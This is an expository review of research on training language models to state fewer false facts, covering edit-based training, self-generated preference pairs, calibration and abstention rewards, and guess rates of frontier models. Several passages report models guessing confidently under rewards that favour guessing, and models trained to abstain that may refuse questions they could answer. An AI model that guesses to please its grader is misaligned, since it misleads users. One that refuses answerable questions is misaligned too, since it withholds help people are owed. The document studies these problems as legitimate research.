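A developer can avoid reinforcing the shared text by training only on the words that need to change. *Edit, Don't Imitate* (Ye, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this for geometry problems with diagrams. The teacher model is given a description of the diagram, a verified solution and the student's wrong answer, and is instructed to correct the answer with the smallest possible edits. It then assigns a probability to each token the student wrote, without writing a corrected answer itself. Training uses only tokens that the teacher rates as less likely than the student does, about 2% of the total. In one answer of 515 tokens, a teacher without the editing instruction flagged 224, many of them in correct passages. With the instruction, the teacher flagged the phrase that misidentified the triangle's hypotenuse.

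This raised a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 32.1% to 55.4%, compared with 48.7% for a teacher that had the description but not the editing instruction. Ye and colleagues stress that the student could in principle read everything in the description from the diagram. They tested mathematics and perception but did not measure confidence.

The method makes the student's wrong answers less likely without supplying replacements. If training suppressed 1868 in the Wrenfield draft, some of its probability would go to 1874, which is no better. Because the teacher has the correct answer, it would probably flag "I'm not sure" as well.

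Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, train Qwen3-32B on an editor's replacements for parts of its reasoning. The model often ignored instructions about how to reason, such as to think in Chinese. The editor finds the first violation and replaces a span averaging less than two tokens, and the model continues from there. The editor repeats this until the reasoning complies. Training raises the probability of the replacements and penalizes drift from the original model elsewhere.

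Compliance rose from 13% to 87%. Ordinary SFT on the same edited texts, with every token as a target, raised it to only 40%. When the team kept collecting new mistakes from the model as it trained, compliance reached 97%. Accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell from 61% to 59%. The study didn't test honesty either.

The same procedure could teach a model to hedge. An editor could replace the year in the Wrenfield draft with "a year" and let the model continue, perhaps with "that I can't recall". Nearly all the training would then go into expressing doubt where the model would have guessed. If the editor put in 1871 instead, nearly all of it would go into a single fact the model doesn't know.

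## Preference pairs drawn from the model's own outputs

A developer can sample several Wrenfield drafts and train the model to favour the most accurate one, instead of correcting the year in a single draft. The model writes both answers in every pair, and the outside critic only chooses between them.

### Building a factuality pair

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, set out a recipe that later work has largely followed:

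1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, such as ten short biographies of one person.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into atomic claims.
3. A judge scores every claim, and the answer's score is the average.
4. In any two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs, minus the ties.
5. SFT on all the sampled answers comes first, then DPO on the pairs.

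The experiments used two methods to score claims. The first checks each claim against Wikipedia. The second uses no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, a model answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of those answers that fall in the largest group of matching answers.

Suppose one draft reads "Wrenfield built railway bridges and died in 1868" and another stops after "bridges". The Wikipedia judge scores the first 0.5 and the second 1. The consistency judge scores the first about 0.65, because the most common year comes up in only six of twenty answers, and the second 1. Both judges score the draft without a year higher.

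The two judges disagree about a draft that gives 1871 by luck. The Wikipedia judge gives it full marks and prefers it to the 1868 draft, so an on-policy pair can still reward a claim the model doesn't know. The consistency judge gives it 0.65, as it would for any other year, because it scores how consistently the model answers the question. This makes the consistency judge a better guide to what the model knows, but it doesn't catch the misprinted birth year, which scores 1 because the model repeats it every time.

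Neither judge rewards expressions of doubt, because splitting an answer into claims tends to remove the hedges. Pairs built this way mostly train a model to leave out doubtful facts rather than express uncertainty about them.

The table shows average claims per answer for Llama 2 7B.

| Training | True, biographies | False, biographies | True, medical answers | False, medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
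| SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Pairs from the Wikipedia judge | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Pairs from the consistency judge | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training with the consistency judge removed as many false claims from the biographies as training with the Wikipedia judge, but left about one fewer true claim in each. It was less reliable for the older Llama 1, whose medical answers gained an average of half a false claim. Human fact-checkers confirmed the benefit of the Wikipedia judge: they rated 58% of the claims in Llama 1's biographies as accurate after SFT and 85% after DPO.

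Llama 1 generated the answers in all of these pairs, so Llama 2's gains came from text that was technically off-policy. The two models probably encode much the same facts about well-known people, and that may matter more than which model generated the answers.

Scoring answers as a whole has two side effects. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that the more accurate of two answers tends to be the shorter one, so DPO can train the model to write much shorter answers. The preferred answer may also contain false sentences, and DPO makes these more likely along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids the second problem by training only on the true sentences in the preferred answer and the false ones in the rejected answer.

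### FLAME's comparison of sources

In a pilot study for *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared several sources of training targets on one task. The pretrained Llama 2 7B wrote ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory and ten more with Wikipedia passages in its prompt, so the two sets differ only in this privileged context. The team then trained on this text in four ways and tested the resulting models on biographies of 183 other people.

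| | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained model, with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on text written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on text written with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own pairs, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring retrieval text to text from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

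Under both SFT and DPO, the model trained on the more accurate text was less accurate. The DPO gap is far too large to dismiss, but the SFT gap is only 2.2 points, about two extra false claims per biography, and would take repeated runs to confirm.

Lin and colleagues think the retrieval text contained facts the model didn't know, so training the model to write like it taught the model to state unfamiliar things. The claim counts fit this explanation. The last model made about 48 claims per biography, compared with 36 for the pretrained one, with slightly fewer true claims and 13 more false ones. It seems to have learned to include the kind of detail found in Wikipedia without having Wikipedia to draw on.

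But the two DPO runs also differ in how they chose the preferred text. The 41.6 run used FActScore to rank the pairs. The 23.5 run always preferred the retrieval text, presumably including some cases where it was less accurate than the biography written from memory.

That also means the model's own writing was always the rejected answer. DPO can therefore reduce its loss by suppressing whatever is typical of the model's own text, including true claims, without making the retrieval text likely. The trained model could then produce writing that resembles neither source. DPO can't reduce its loss this way when both answers in a pair come from the same source.

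Length is another possible explanation, but an unlikely one. In the table, the biographies written with retrieval contain slightly fewer claims than those written from memory (34.5 against 36.4), so the preferred text probably wasn't longer.

One could test the unknown-facts explanation by deleting from the retrieval text every claim that the model can't recall, then repeating the DPO run. If the score still collapsed, unknown facts would not be the main cause. Until someone tries this, the pilot is convincing evidence that using accurate text as the preferred answer can do harm, but much less convincing evidence of the cause. The outside corrections to image descriptions didn't do this harm, but the model could see the evidence for them.

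Training on the model's own pairs gave a modest gain of 2.5 points over the pretrained model. Tian and colleagues gained much more from nearly the same recipe, perhaps because they used well-known people, while Lin and colleagues deliberately included obscure ones. When the model knows little about a person, all ten of its drafts may be guesses, so choosing the best one doesn't help much.

### The same writer with a different judge

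In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues used the same model to write all the answers and varied how they were ranked. They trained Llama 2 70B on human answers, then had it write the answers for two kinds of pairs. The model itself ranked one kind by helpfulness, and a fact-checker with access to Wikipedia ranked the other by accuracy. In the last column, GPT-4 compares each model's answers to general requests with those of the model trained on the helpfulness pairs.

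| Pairs | FActScore, biographies | True claims | False claims | Wins on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Ranked for helpfulness | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Ranked for accuracy | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Both kinds | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |

Training on the helpfulness pairs added 8.2 false claims to the average biography and only 3.5 true ones. Biographies also became 22% longer, because the judge rated detailed answers higher. The helpfulness pairs were as on-policy as the accuracy pairs, so the source of the text can't explain why the accuracy pairs raised the score and the helpfulness pairs lowered it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because there were 18,454 helpfulness pairs and only 3,315 accuracy pairs, and the two sets used different prompts.

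Human raters also favour longer and more confident answers, though the evidence about confidence is less direct. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the rewards used in standard preference training were higher for longer answers. On confidence, Schulman's remark that raters approve of what sounds right is an informed opinion, and the crowd workers who judged imitations of ChatGPT to be nearly as good as the original had missed factual errors in fluent text. Neither separates the effect of tone from that of everything else in an answer.

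### Grading that rewards guesses

A judge can encourage guessing even if it doesn't prefer confident prose. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a grader who gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit at best. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so the incentive can affect a model even if nobody trains it on the benchmarks.

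On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

The argument also traces guessing to pretraining, before SFT begins. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate must be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the training text contains no errors and many abstentions. Later training can push the error rate below this bound, because it need not keep the model calibrated in the required sense. But on this account, a developer who removes every claim the model doesn't know from the SFT targets still starts with a model that guesses,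 and may then select for guessing.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affects a simple remedy, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. They tried it on four frontier models from late 2025, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Abstaining lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would have placed the more careful version lower. When each error lost a point, abstaining raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same reversal.

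The team also tried stating the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. With a penalty of three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows that common scores discourage a useful remedy, but it doesn't establish how much of any model's guessing those scores caused.

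Preference pairs create the same kind of incentive. Suppose a judge ranks a right answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. "I don't know" then beats a guess in 70% of pairs on questions the model gets right 30% of the time, but in only 40% of pairs on questions it gets right 60% of the time. If the model can't tell which of its guesses are right, training should favour abstaining when the chance of being right is below 50%, just as a one-point penalty would. That threshold may be fine for a question about the year an engineer died, but a question about a drug dose needs a much higher one, which a plain ranking can't encode.

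### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effects of training a model only on its own answers with a reward that does not account for abstention. They used reinforcement learning to train four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. On those problems, only "I don't know" earned the point.

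| | Unanswerable maths refused, standard → mixed | Unanswerable factual questions refused, standard → mixed | AMC 2023 accuracy, standard → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |

All four models refused less often after the standard training. In both versions of the training, the models learned only from answers they wrote themselves, so on-policy text didn't prevent the drop. Changing a tenth of the problems, and the reward for those problems, restored refusals in the three larger models but had little effect on the smallest.

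Accuracy fell most on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. On the easier MATH-500, it did not fall for three models and fell 3 points for Llama. Some of the drop may come from answerable problems mislabeled as unanswerable. In a manual check of 300 altered problems, about 13% did not meet the standard for being unanswerable, and mislabeling can reward a model for refusing a problem it could solve.

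The tests included answerable questions only in mathematics, so a model that refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also have refused many factual questions that it could answer. The mathematics results may not apply to factual questions, because a missing number is visible in the prompt, but nothing in a question about Wrenfield shows that the model has forgotten the date.

### Rewards for calibration and abstention

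Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $a=1$ for a right answer and $a=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. That reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right. If its answer about Wrenfield has a 5% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence gives an expected reward of −0.72, while stating 5% gives 0.0025.

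The squared penalty matters because a logarithmic penalty, though it also rewards honest confidence, can score a deliberately false answer above the model's best one. If the best answer has a 30% chance of being right, its expected score is −0.31, while a deliberately false answer labeled 0% likely scores exactly zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions with supporting paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence to answer.

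| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward improved calibration on the training task but worsened it on the other tests. RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the training task, though it lowered accuracy there by 0.9 points, and it halved the error on the other tests.

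For mathematics, the team also tried starting with SFT on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best calibration of any method, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly, which Damani and colleagues suspect was due to forgetting. Training on a few hundred targets from another model may therefore have both improved calibration and damaged knowledge.

RLCR never makes abstaining worthwhile, because an answer with honestly low confidence always earns a little reward. *TruthRL* rewards abstention directly, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Training compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If six of eight answers are wrong and two are abstentions, a scheme that gives 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else scores all eight the same, so the model learns nothing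 from them. When wrong answers get −1 instead, the two abstentions score above the group's average, and the model learns to favor them.

More generally, abstaining scores above the group's average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the same 50% threshold. In the experiments, abstention fell almost to zero with the two-level reward but persisted with the three-level one. Abstention declined over training in groups that contained a right answer, so the model wasn't simply learning to refuse under the three-level reward.

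A newer method changes the weight of each attempt and leaves the reward unchanged. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) have the model predict whether its answer will pass, then double the weight of attempts where the prediction was wrong. They added this to the self-distillation method SDPO. At the end of training on science questions, 23.9% of the answers the model predicted would pass were wrong, compared with 34.2% under plain SDPO. On tool use, the rate was 33.6% instead of 40.7%. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 point on science questions and 0.5 points on tool use.

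Much of that improvement didn't depend on the model's predictions, though. Giving extra weight to every failure brought the science figure down to 25.0%, and giving it to randomly chosen attempts brought the tool figure down to 36.3%. The predictions account for perhaps 1 to 3 points.

### How often current models guess

Frontier models differ widely in how often they guess. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions that it couldn't answer correctly, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). The firm also reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and, for Google's models, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

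If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a 59% rate would mean about 24 false answers and a 4% rate would mean fewer than two. The rate doesn't measure needless refusals, so a model can lower it by declining questions it would have got right.

The developers haven't disclosed enough about their training for outsiders to attribute the differences to training targets. Rewards, system prompts and the amount of reasoning before each answer could all contribute. The differences do support a point in OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the argument by Kalai and colleagues: false answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

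### When every sample is wrong

Drawing both answers in a pair from the model keeps the training text within what the model can already write. It also removes differences between sources that DPO might otherwise reinforce. But the samples alone aren't enough to tell which answer is true. Disagreement among them can show where the model is unsure, but a judge still has to use that to mark abstaining as the preferred answer.

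Even a perfect judge can only choose among the answers the model produces. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, prove that rewarding correctness doesn't change a model that always gives the same wrong answer, because it never produces a better answer to reward. Penalizing errors wouldn't help in a method that compares answers within a group, since every answer would receive the same penalty.

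Wrenfield's misprinted birth year is such a case. When asked directly, the model answers 1807 in all ten samples, so there is no pair to train on. In biographies, the Wikipedia judge would rank drafts higher if they omit the birth year, and the model could learn to leave it out. It would not learn the correct year, 1809, because none of its drafts contains it. Someone would have to put 1809 into a target, which means training the model on a claim it can't yet recall.
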